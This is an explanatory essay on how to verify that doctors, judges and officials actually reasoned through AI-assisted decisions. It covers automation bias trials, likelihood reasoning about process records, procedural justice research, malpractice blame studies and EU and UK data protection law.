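# Verifying that a professional reasoned through an AI-assisted decision

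## What does it mean to show that a professional reasoned through a decision?

In an AI-assisted decision, a doctor, lawyer, judge or official sees an AI system's output on a case before deciding, and is responsible for the result. The output may be a mark on a scan, a draft order, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. Hospitals, courts and agencies keep a professional in this role because they assume that person will think about the case. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that this arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, and that they do not always do so.

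Nobody can observe a professional's thinking directly. Afterwards, there is only a process record, meaning any trace of how the person decided, such as a log, a note, a signature or written reasons. But a professional who thought hard and one who barely looked can leave the same trace.

Suppose software reads a CT scan of a patient's blood vessels and flags a blocked artery in the brain before a radiologist on a stroke service opens the scan. She then opens it, agrees and signs the report. Speed matters in stroke care. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in four stroke centres where automated detection, combined with group messaging, brought forward the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. So if the radiologist signs forty seconds after the flag, she may have seen an obvious blockage, or she may have trusted the software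 and only glanced at the scan.

Suppose a law clerk hands a judge a draft order prepared with a generative AI tool. The draft sets out the facts, quotes the statute, cites earlier cases and reaches a result. The judge signs it, and it goes onto the docket, the court's official register of the case.

Something close to this happened in two US federal courts in 2025. Wingate, a district judge in Mississippi, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting aid for an order of July 20, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reported that an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had done legal research with ChatGPT, and that the resulting order contained quotations that did not exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law,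 people who did not appear in the case and fake quotes attributed to defendants. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reported that both judges withdrew their opinions, but only after litigants had pointed out the errors. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026 an appeals court vacated Wingate's preliminary injunction and gave the case to another judge.

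FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* notes that the two judges also blamed premature docket entry, so a draft may have gone out before the usual review rather than after a judge read it and approved it with little scrutiny. Someone who had only the order could not tell which had happened. A judge may not always know what is in an order she has signed, either. In *Judges On AI*, Matthewman (2026), himself a judge, describes the prospect of learning that an order entered earlier contains invented citations.

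### Four things a record might show

"She reasoned through it" can mean several things, and a record that supports one of them may say nothing about the others. Someone who asks for proof could want to know:

- That the person looked at the case. The radiologist went through the scan itself and not only the flagged slice. The judge read what the parties had filed as well as the draft.
- That the person formed a view of their own. The radiologist had an opinion about the artery that did not come from the flag. The judge had an opinion about which side should win.
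- That the person checked the AI's grounds. The radiologist examined the flagged vessel and considered whether an imaging fault could explain its appearance. The judge, or someone working for her, opened each cited case and found the quotation in it.
- That the person can defend the conclusion. If a surgeon or an appeals court asked why, she could answer, and could say what would have changed her mind.

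These come apart easily. A judge can verify every citation in a draft and still have no view on whether the plaintiffs deserve an injunction. A radiologist can reach her own reading of the scan, find that it matches the flag, and never ask what set the flag off. And a person who did none of the first three may still manage a fluent defence, because the AI's output supplies one. (Whether a good defence amounts to understanding, that is, to grasping why the conclusion holds, is an old question in philosophy.)

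Most rules that require a human in the process guarantee less than any of these. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by its causal role. A person whose sign-off is required before a decision can take effect is a gate in the process, "however routine" the sign-off is. But they add that two people in identical causal roles may differ fundamentally in how they reach their judgement, with one forming it independently of the system and the other through it. A mandatory signature therefore secures the causal role but doesn't show how the signer reached their judgement.

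Knowing that AI was involved does not help much either. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, gives the example of two academic peer reviewers who both use AI. One works out the objections to a paper herself and has a model polish the wording, while the other submits objections that the model wrote and that he could not evaluate or defend. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, reported using hidden prompts to identify reviewers who had apparently broken its strictest rule against AI use. Ye objects that catching them reveals little about which parts of the review they had delegated. Even a full trace of who wrote what can show where a judgement came from, but not whether the reviewer made it her own. Ye proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which somebody must be able to explain the reasoning and respond to challenge.

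How much work checking takes depends on the kind of output. An invented quotation is easy to catch by opening the case and looking for it. A flag on a scan is also fairly easy to check, since it points to a place. A diagnosis written out in confident prose is harder. Sánchez suggests that checking one takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently, and that this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. No trial in the review tested this hypothesis. If it is right, then for some outputs there is almost no difference between checking the AI's grounds and forming a view of one's own.

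### When following the AI is reasonable

Agreeing with the AI is not a fault in itself. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, with 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist who knows that a tool has performed well on similar scans has a good reason to follow it when she is unsure.

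In some settings, more independence might even do harm. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. By Sánchez's account, the median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 working alone. A physician who had adopted the model's answers would probably have outscored most colleagues. This was a single trial with six written cases, so it is weak evidence about live patients. But Medical Economics reports a similar view in a 2026 essay in JAMA, a leading medical journal, which holds that where AI consistently outperforms humans, it also outperforms humans and AI working together.

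Some systems have no signer. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, also in Sánchez's review, an autonomous system screened for eye disease with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and no specialist reread the images. No one assumes that a person reasoned about each of those eyes, but a signed report encourages readers to assume that the signer reasoned about the case.

The evidence must therefore show engagement, which means attending to the case and weighing the AI's output, whatever the professional concludes. The opposite is rubber-stamping, or approving an output without examining the case. A radiologist may agree with the software all week whether they are engaged or rubber-stamping.

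### Automation bias

Reasonable deference can gradually become automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias: acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. Both were known from aviation and monitoring work long before current AI.

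Sánchez describes an experiment on each form, both with mammograms. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the second experiment, ten British screening readers worked with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Both studies used far more errors than a reader would normally see, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

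*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. The 22 physicians in the control group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the investigators inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know who was in which group scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

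*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

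The average covers all six cases, but only three contained errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the altered cases was nearer 28 points. The trial was small, however, and as Sánchez observes, it had no untrained group for comparison, so we cannot tell how much the course helped, if at all. Averages like these establish that wrong advice sways trained people, but they do not identify who stopped thinking. The trial measured answers, not reasoning, and a physician who scored badly may have copied the recommendation or may have thought about it carefully and found it persuasive.

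A follow-up trial has the same gap. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. The treatment group saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light warning for each case, computed from the ratings of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good news for patients, but a physician who becomes cautious at a red light may only be deferring to the three other models instead of ChatGPT.

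### Why correct results do not settle the matter

High accuracy does not by itself show that a professional reasoned through a decision. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, a person who accepts every one of its outputs is also right 95% of the time, without having examined any of them.

In an invented but plausible example, this person and a careful colleague each decide the same 1,000 cases. The stamper gets 950 right. The colleague catches 30 of the system's 50 errors but also overrides 30 correct outputs, so she gets 950 right too. If she had overridden 40 correct outputs, she would have scored 940 and looked like the worse professional. The two people differ in how they handle the 50 cases where the system was wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows which cases those are. A small sample may not contain any. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, more than a third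 of all batches of 20 cases contain no AI error, and the stamper gets a perfect score on those batches.

Researchers who study reliance on AI face the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four patterns, all of which depend on what the person decided before seeing the advice. Someone who was right can reject or accept wrong advice, and someone who was wrong can accept or reject correct advice. If the first decision and the advice agree, researchers cannot infer whether the person relied on the advice. Nobody stored the radiologist's first reading, if she had one, so even a disagreement with the AI would be visible only if it remained in the report.

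When researchers have a professional's initial assessment, they can count how often wrong AI guidance overturns a correct one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, reports that AI generally improved performance, but also a 7% rate of cases in which wrong AI guidance overturned a correct initial assessment. Final accuracy alone would have shown the improvement but not these reversals. More experienced professionals tended to depend less on the system.

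### The likelihood test

Results cannot settle whether a professional reasoned through a decision, so verification depends on how strongly a record of the process indicates reasoning. A record is evidence of reasoning only to the extent that it is more likely to exist when the person reasoned than when they did not. This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

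Suppose that radiologists in a department engage with 70% of the flagged scans they sign off on. The probability that a given report had an engaged author is then 0.7. Seeing the signature doesn't change that probability, because every report has one, whether or not its author was engaged.

Next, suppose that 95% of reports by engaged authors also contain a remark about the scan that was not in the software's output. Suppose 30% of reports by unengaged authors do too, perhaps because some people paste in stock phrases. Out of 1,000 reports, 700 have an engaged author, and 665 of those contain the remark. Of the other 300, 90 contain it. The remark therefore raises the probability that the author was engaged from 70% to about 88% (665 of 755), but roughly one in eight reports with the remark is still by someone who did not examine the case.

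The same arithmetic gives quite different answers when the figures change:

| Record (all figures invented) | Found if engaged | Found if not engaged | Probability of engagement, starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Remark present | 95% | 30% | 0.88 |
| Remark absent | 5% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Remark present, after staff learn that auditors look for it | 95% | 90% | 0.71 |
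| A rarer record, such as a documented correction of the AI's measurement | 20% | 2% | 0.96 |

The ratio between the two middle columns determines how strong each piece of evidence is. A documented correction is uncommon even among engaged radiologists, but it is the strongest evidence in the table because radiologists who do not engage hardly ever produce one. The absence of a correction is only weak evidence that a radiologist did not engage. A record can also lose nearly all its value as evidence, even if it looks the same, once people who do not engage have a reason to produce it.

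The probability also depends on how common engagement is to begin with. In a department where only 20% of signed reports had an engaged author, the same remark would raise the probability to about 0.44, so engagement would still be less likely than not. Records produced by the same action count as one piece of evidence, as when a single click both opens the scan and writes a line in the log.

The ratio also depends on which of the four things is in question. A log showing that the judge had the parties' filings open for an hour is much more likely if she looked at the case than if she didn't. It is only slightly more likely if she can defend the order than if she can't, because plenty of people who read for an hour still couldn't defend it.

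We rarely know the two percentages outside invented examples, but a clinical trial sometimes gives some indication of what a record can distinguish. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's input with the notes of those who had not, and a classifier could do little better than chance at telling them apart. The investigators took this as evidence that the physicians had not directly adopted the AI's text. That seems a fair conclusion about copying, but it also means that someone reading a single note could hardly tell from its text whether the chatbot had been involved, let alone whether the physician had thought about its output.

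## Why does it matter that a person reasoned, if the answer is right?

Checking whether a radiologist reasoned about a scan takes work and has little point unless her reasoning matters. One can reasonably doubt that it does. If the software correctly flagged a blocked artery and a surgeon removed the clot in time, the patient did well whether the radiologist studied the scan or only glanced at it.

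People usually argue that reasoning matters because nobody knows at the time which outputs are right, so hospitals want radiologists who would notice the wrong ones. This argument is about results, and it gets weaker as the software improves. Other arguments rely less on error rates. People accept decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair, an effect psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Some legal philosophers also hold that officials owe the people they judge real consideration, even when it would not change the result.

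### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the fairness of the way someone reaches a decision, rather than the fairness of the result. Research on it began with court disputes. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, staged disputes in the laboratory and compared procedures in which each side presents its own evidence with procedures in which an official gathers it. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) distinguishes control over the decision from control over the process, which includes choosing the facts and arguments that reach the decision-maker. People were willing to let a neutral third party decide if they kept control over the process. Thibaut and Walker thought this was because people who present their own evidence have a better chance of influencing the outcome.

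On this account, control over the process matters only if the evidence reaches someone who considers it. Suppose a woman appeals against the loss of a benefit and attaches a ten-page letter. If the official never opens the letter and signs a refusal that software drafted from the application form, she had no control over the process, even though the file shows that she presented her case.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge a procedure. The procedure should be consistent across people and over time, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to correction, representative of the people it affects, and ethical. None of these rules requires a human decision-maker, and software may well be more consistent than a tired judge. Correction is harder to automate, because someone has to be able to recognize a wrong decision and reopen it.

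Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, also psychologists, shifted attention from influence to relationships. They argued that people treat a procedure as a sign of their standing in the group, and so they look for:

- voice, the chance to tell their side;
- neutrality, which means even-handed decisions based on facts;
- respect for their dignity and rights;
- trustworthy motives, or a sincere effort by the decision-maker to do right by them.

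The last of these is the closest to reasoning. A litigant cannot see whether a judge is making an effort, so she infers it from signs such as the judge asking questions or referring to something the litigant said.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews evidence that litigants who believe they received procedural justice are more likely to recognise a tribunal's authority and accept its ruling. It also cites work by Tyler in which people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

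### Being heard when it cannot change the result

People seem to value voice partly for its influence on a decision and partly for itself, whereas Thibaut and Walker's explanation implies that nobody would care about speaking once the decision was final. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in an experiment published in 1990. An experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some never. The students who spoke too late rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did, but less fair than those who spoke in time. Chen and colleagues give the standard explanation for why people value voice for itself, which is that an invitation to speak acknowledges a person's agency and membership of the community.

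According to the research that Chen and colleagues review, the effect also depends on people feeling that someone heard them and that their participation was not a sham. In a 2002 study they cite, Avery and Quiñones separated the opportunity to speak from actually speaking, and found that speaking up made people rate the procedure as less fair when they had little hope of influencing the decision.

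People also rate a procedure as fairer when the decision-maker gives reasons, provided those reasons seem sincere and adequate. The losing side usually wants reasons most, and people accept specific ones more readily.

### What officials owe people

The findings so far describe people's feelings about fairness, which can be mistaken. An official might privately decide to refuse a claimant, then listen politely to her for half an hour. She might leave satisfied, although he never considered her case. Another official might spend a day on a file and send a two-line refusal, leaving the claimant convinced that nobody read it.

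The moral claim is that the first official wronged the claimant even though she was happy with the hearing. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher whom Chen and colleagues discuss, argues that law respects people by dealing with them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them. Lon Fuller, an earlier legal theorist, held that the distinguishing feature of adjudication is that the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. In his view, whatever destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of adjudication. Chen and colleagues infer that if machines cannot respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms.

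A judge who signs a draft without reading it creates the same problem as a machine that cannot respond to reasons, even though the judge is able to respond to them. In both cases, the parties addressed their arguments to someone, but nobody with authority over the case weighed them.

The claim about perception and the moral claim therefore need different evidence. A court can survey people to find out whether they think a process was fair, but it needs evidence about the judge to find out whether the judge gave a defendant's arguments real consideration. The defendant's opinion of the hearing is a poor substitute for that evidence.

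The moral claim also seems stronger for some decisions than for others. A judge exercises power over a defendant, who has made arguments and is entitled to have them answered. A patient with a suspected stroke has made no argument to the radiologist. He is owed competent care and perhaps an honest account of who or what read his scan, but it is less clear that he is entitled to have a human think it over. Some medical decisions do resemble the judge's. A doctor deciding whether a frail patient should have a risky operation, for example, needs to take in what the patient says about the life he wants.

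### Why people rated human judges as fairer

Chen and colleagues asked whether Americans see human judges as fairer than AI judges, and why. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people a short story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether someone could follow how the decision was made. In the hearing before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The bail stories described both the human and the algorithm as very accurate.

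On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided than when a human did. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.31. The gap did not differ detectably between the case about a smudged camera lens and the manslaughter case, although deciding on a prison sentence involves much more moral judgement.

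In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58. A hearing added 0.29 and an understandable decision another 0.30, which together roughly cancel the gap. An algorithm that offered both did about as well as a human who offered neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A hearing helped somewhat less before an algorithm (about 0.23 points) than before a human (0.36), but the difference could be due to chance.

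The larger experiment also examined possible reasons for the gap. Participants estimated how often the decision-maker was correct. They also rated whether it had considered all relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. Chen and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate belief. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, people who thought a human and an algorithm equally accurate would also have rated them equally fair.

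Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Understanding of John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and voice for only 2.0%. Participants apparently preferred human judges more because they expected humans to be accurate and thorough than because humans can empathise.

This analysis is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers randomly assigned the type of judge but not the participants' beliefs. A participant who disliked the idea of an AI judge might have marked it down on every question. The researchers adjusted for how much each participant trusted legal authorities, but they acknowledge that no data could verify the assumption they needed.

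Still, the result on thoroughness matters because considering all the relevant facts is close to engagement. If people regard human judges as fairer partly because they expect them to consider everything relevant, a judge who signs a draft unread benefits from a belief that is false in her case. But the experiments did not include human judges who use AI, so they don't show how people would rate her if they knew she hadn't read the draft.

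### Human officials who use algorithms

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) did include that combination. The 1,598 participants, recruited in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks, each read about three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. They did not learn the result of any particular case.

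The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arrangements. In one, a human official analysed the case and decided. In another, an algorithm decided and nobody could override it. In the other two, the official received an algorithm's assessment and had the final say. She always analysed the case herself before deciding in the high-involvement version, while in the low-involvement version she usually relied on the algorithm alone and only sometimes did her own analysis.

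Mean fairness ratings, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), were as follows:

| Arrangement | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, with high human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, with low human involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm only | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

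Participants preferred the arrangement in which the official always did her own analysis. The differences were modest, and even full automation scored above the middle of the scale. But participants did notice how much work the official did. High involvement scored about a third of a point higher than low involvement, even though the algorithm and the person in charge were the same.

Less encouragingly, the ratings for low involvement and for a human working alone did not differ significantly across the three decisions. Participants knew that the low-involvement official came close to rubber-stamping, yet they rated her clearly lower than a human board working alone only for school admissions.

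Participants rated high involvement fairest partly because they expected the official and the algorithm to be more accurate together than the official alone. But accuracy did not explain their dislike of full automation, since they thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the human and still rated it less fair. This differs from what Chen and colleagues found, and it is not obvious why. One study described a man who had just lost, while the other left the outcome open. The samples also differed, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's was 63% men.

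### Whom people blame after a mistake

Ratings of a procedure in the abstract may not predict how people react when it injures someone. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical lawsuit.

In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and needs a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist disagrees and reports no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make a bleed much worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

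Half of the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that he had looked at it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. When asked whether he had met his duty of care, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) in the first group sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second.

In both versions, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury. The only difference was the extra reading, which lowered the share of jurors against him by about 22 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore the reasons. Jurors may have given him credit for effort, or for forming his own opinion. Or they may have inferred that the bleed was hard to see, since a radiologist had looked twice and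 missed it.

In a second set of experiments, reported in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked people how responsible a hospital was for harm to a patient, and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. An adverse event is an unintended injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*).

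The first experiment had 299 participants, nearly all in the United Kingdom. They held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone (a mean rating of 5.80), less when a physician had worked with AI (5.10), and least when a physician had worked alone (4.67). Complaints and legal action followed the same order.

The second experiment, with 602 participants, distinguished three forms of collaboration between physician and AI, which the researchers called autonomous, sequential and interactive. Higher numbers mean more blame:

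| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

A physician's presence was not enough to reduce blame, since reactions to autonomous or sequential collaboration did not differ significantly from reactions to AI alone. Interactive collaboration reduced attributed responsibility and complaints to about the level for a physician working alone. For legal action, the difference between interactive collaboration and AI alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), so the experiment leaves open whether interactive collaboration would make legal action against a hospital less likely.

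In both studies, participants cared how the human and the AI worked together, not only whether a human took part. But they read a description of the work and took it as true. A real jury would have to infer what the radiologist did from a log or his own testimony.

### When the procedure does no work

In the malpractice case, the extra reading did not help the patient. A hospital could conclude that it only needs to appear careful. Chen and colleagues see a similar danger with AI judges, which could hold long hearings that never affect the outcome and give explanations that calm people down but are untrue. Some critics of procedural justice research say people who accept such a process are victims of false consciousness, because they believe they have received justice when they have not.

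The jurors' judgment may still have been sound, because they had to decide whether the radiologist met his duty of care, which depends on his conduct. If reading scans before seeing the AI's result prevents some mistakes over thousands of patients, a radiologist who does it is more careful than one who doesn't, even when both miss the same bleed.

But this defence doesn't fit the case well, because an independent first reading mainly protects against AI errors, and here the AI was right. The first reading may even have made things worse, because a radiologist who has already decided that there is no bleed could be slower to take the flag seriously. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, nobody knows whether a double read would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, which is where an independent reading ought to help most.

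The defence also requires that the first reading really took place. The study stipulated that it did, but a real hospital would have to rely on a first-judgement record, which stores the professional's own conclusion before the AI's output appears. If lawyers advised every department to keep one, a radiologist could enter "no bleed" after two seconds, and a jury that saw the entry might give him the same credit as a colleague who had studied the scan. Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability. A department under pressure would have a reason to want the lower liability without spending the extra time.

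Public reactions could also discourage independent thought. According to Penn State, an earlier study by the same team found that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable when he had agreed with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that a radiologist who disagrees and turns out to be wrong will have the disagreement used against him. If so, a radiologist who has examined a scan and doubts the AI's flag may be safest going along with it and ordering more tests, which the patient may not need.

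People may not judge a sham procedure unfair even when they know about it. Litigants who discovered invented quotations in the two federal court orders of 2025 had good reason to doubt that anyone had considered their arguments. But in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, participants who knew that an official usually skipped her own analysis still rated the process about as fair as one run by a human alone. People who had lost a real case might be less forgiving.

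The objection succeeds against justifying human reasoning only by its effect on public opinion. If the aim were only to make people feel fairly treated, a convincing performance would be enough and would take less effort. The objection does not refute the moral claim, because a defendant whose arguments nobody weighed has a complaint even if she never finds out. The objection also gives outsiders a reason to check, since institutions can gain public approval without doing the reasoning that the public assumes they do.

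### When the AI alone would do better

A patient could instead complain that, if the software is more accurate than the radiologist, her independent reasoning harms him whenever it leads her to a wrong override. Chen and colleagues likewise accept that greater accuracy would be a reason to favour AI judges, apart from any savings.

The usual defence of keeping a human is that the two do better together. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review, calls this "diagnostic complementarity", and ties it to clearly defined roles that make use of the different strengths of each. Whether it holds in a given clinic depends on a simple comparison. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the professional corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. In a yes-or-no decision, she improves on the AI alone only if

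e × c > (1 − e) × f

Recall the careful colleague who caught 30 of an AI's 50 errors in 1,000 cases. She comes out ahead only if she spoils fewer than 30 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 3.2%. If a better AI is wrong in just 1% of cases and she still corrects 60% of its errors, she rescues six, and now she must spoil fewer than six of 990, or about 0.6%. As the AI improves, she has to become much more reluctant to override it, or much better at telling when to. (The sums treat all errors as equally bad. A hospital might accept several unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid one missed bleed.)

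The evidence from teams is mixed. GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it, and neither the trained physicians in Pakistan nor the professionals in the pathology experiment reliably filtered out wrong advice. The Swedish mammography trial is more favourable to teams, but it did not test the software alone, so it is unclear how much the radiologists contributed to the result.

This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a thinking human always makes the result safer. It doesn't show that AI is better in general, because most of the unfavourable results come from written cases or experiments with unusually many errors. But for a narrow task with a checkable answer, where good trials show that the software does better alone, the objection seems essentially right to me, and a hospital would do better to let the software decide openly than to keep a radiologist only for her signature.

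The objection has less force when nothing can later confirm the answer. A scan can confirm a bleed, but no comparable test can confirm that nine years was the right sentence for manslaughter. In the sentencing story that Chen and colleagues used, the judge had to weigh the nature of the crime, the defendant's history and the stress he was under, and the law did not dictate how. An AI system could accurately predict what sentence most judges would give on those facts, but that sentence would not necessarily be the right one. In decisions like this, calling the answer right partly means that someone weighed the relevant considerations properly, so it is hard to judge the answer apart from the reasoning.

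Many decisions contain both kinds of question. In the bail story, the judge must by law consider how likely John is to flee or commit another offence. These are predictions, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a long line of research in which statistical models usually predict better than people. A judge who replaces a well-tested estimate with her own hunch may jail people who would have come back for trial. But John is also his family's only earner, and an estimate of his flight risk can't determine how much risk justifies locking up a man who has not been convicted. A judge could reasonably accept the software's estimate and still owe John her own thinking about what to do with it. A record that she recalculated the risk would then be poor evidence of the reasoning that matters in his case, and a record of how she weighed the risk against his family's situation would be much better.

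## What do laws and professional rules require of the human?

A judge may owe a defendant her own thinking about bail, but few rules on AI-assisted decisions put the duty that way. Lawmakers and professional bodies make four different demands of the human:

- Presence: a person must take part before the decision takes effect.
- Ability to intervene: a person must understand the system well enough, and have enough power, to reject its output or stop it.
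- Judgement: a person must actually weigh the case.
- Proof: someone must keep a record of what the person did.

A hospital can meet one of these demands and fail the rest. If the software cannot release a report without a radiologist's signature, the hospital has ensured that a radiologist is present. If she also has the training and authority to reject the software's flag, she is able to intervene, even if she signs without looking at the scan. A radiologist who studied the scan properly may still leave no proof that she did.

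### Data protection law and token involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

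Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which suggests that a human's presence is enough to take a decision outside it. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the article as requiring a human whose contribution is necessary for the decision. An official might sign a software-drafted benefit refusal without opening the claimant's letter. His signature is necessary, so on a literal reading the decision is not solely automated and the claimant loses the protection of Article 22.

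European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person doing it must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities also expect organisations to record in their data protection impact assessments how much human involvement there is and at what stage. That record describes the general process, so it doesn't show what happened in the claimant's case.

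The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either organisation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed not to have decided anything.

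Under the judgment, it matters how much the output influenced the decision, as well as whether somebody signed afterwards. But a loan officer who examines every application may also find the scores persuasive, so influence does not by itself show a lack of engagement. It is also unclear how far the judgment's reasoning extends beyond credit scores. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, whereas few radiologists follow software that closely.

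In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do, but ministers can add detail through regulations. The Act also loosened the general restriction on automated decisions but kept tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

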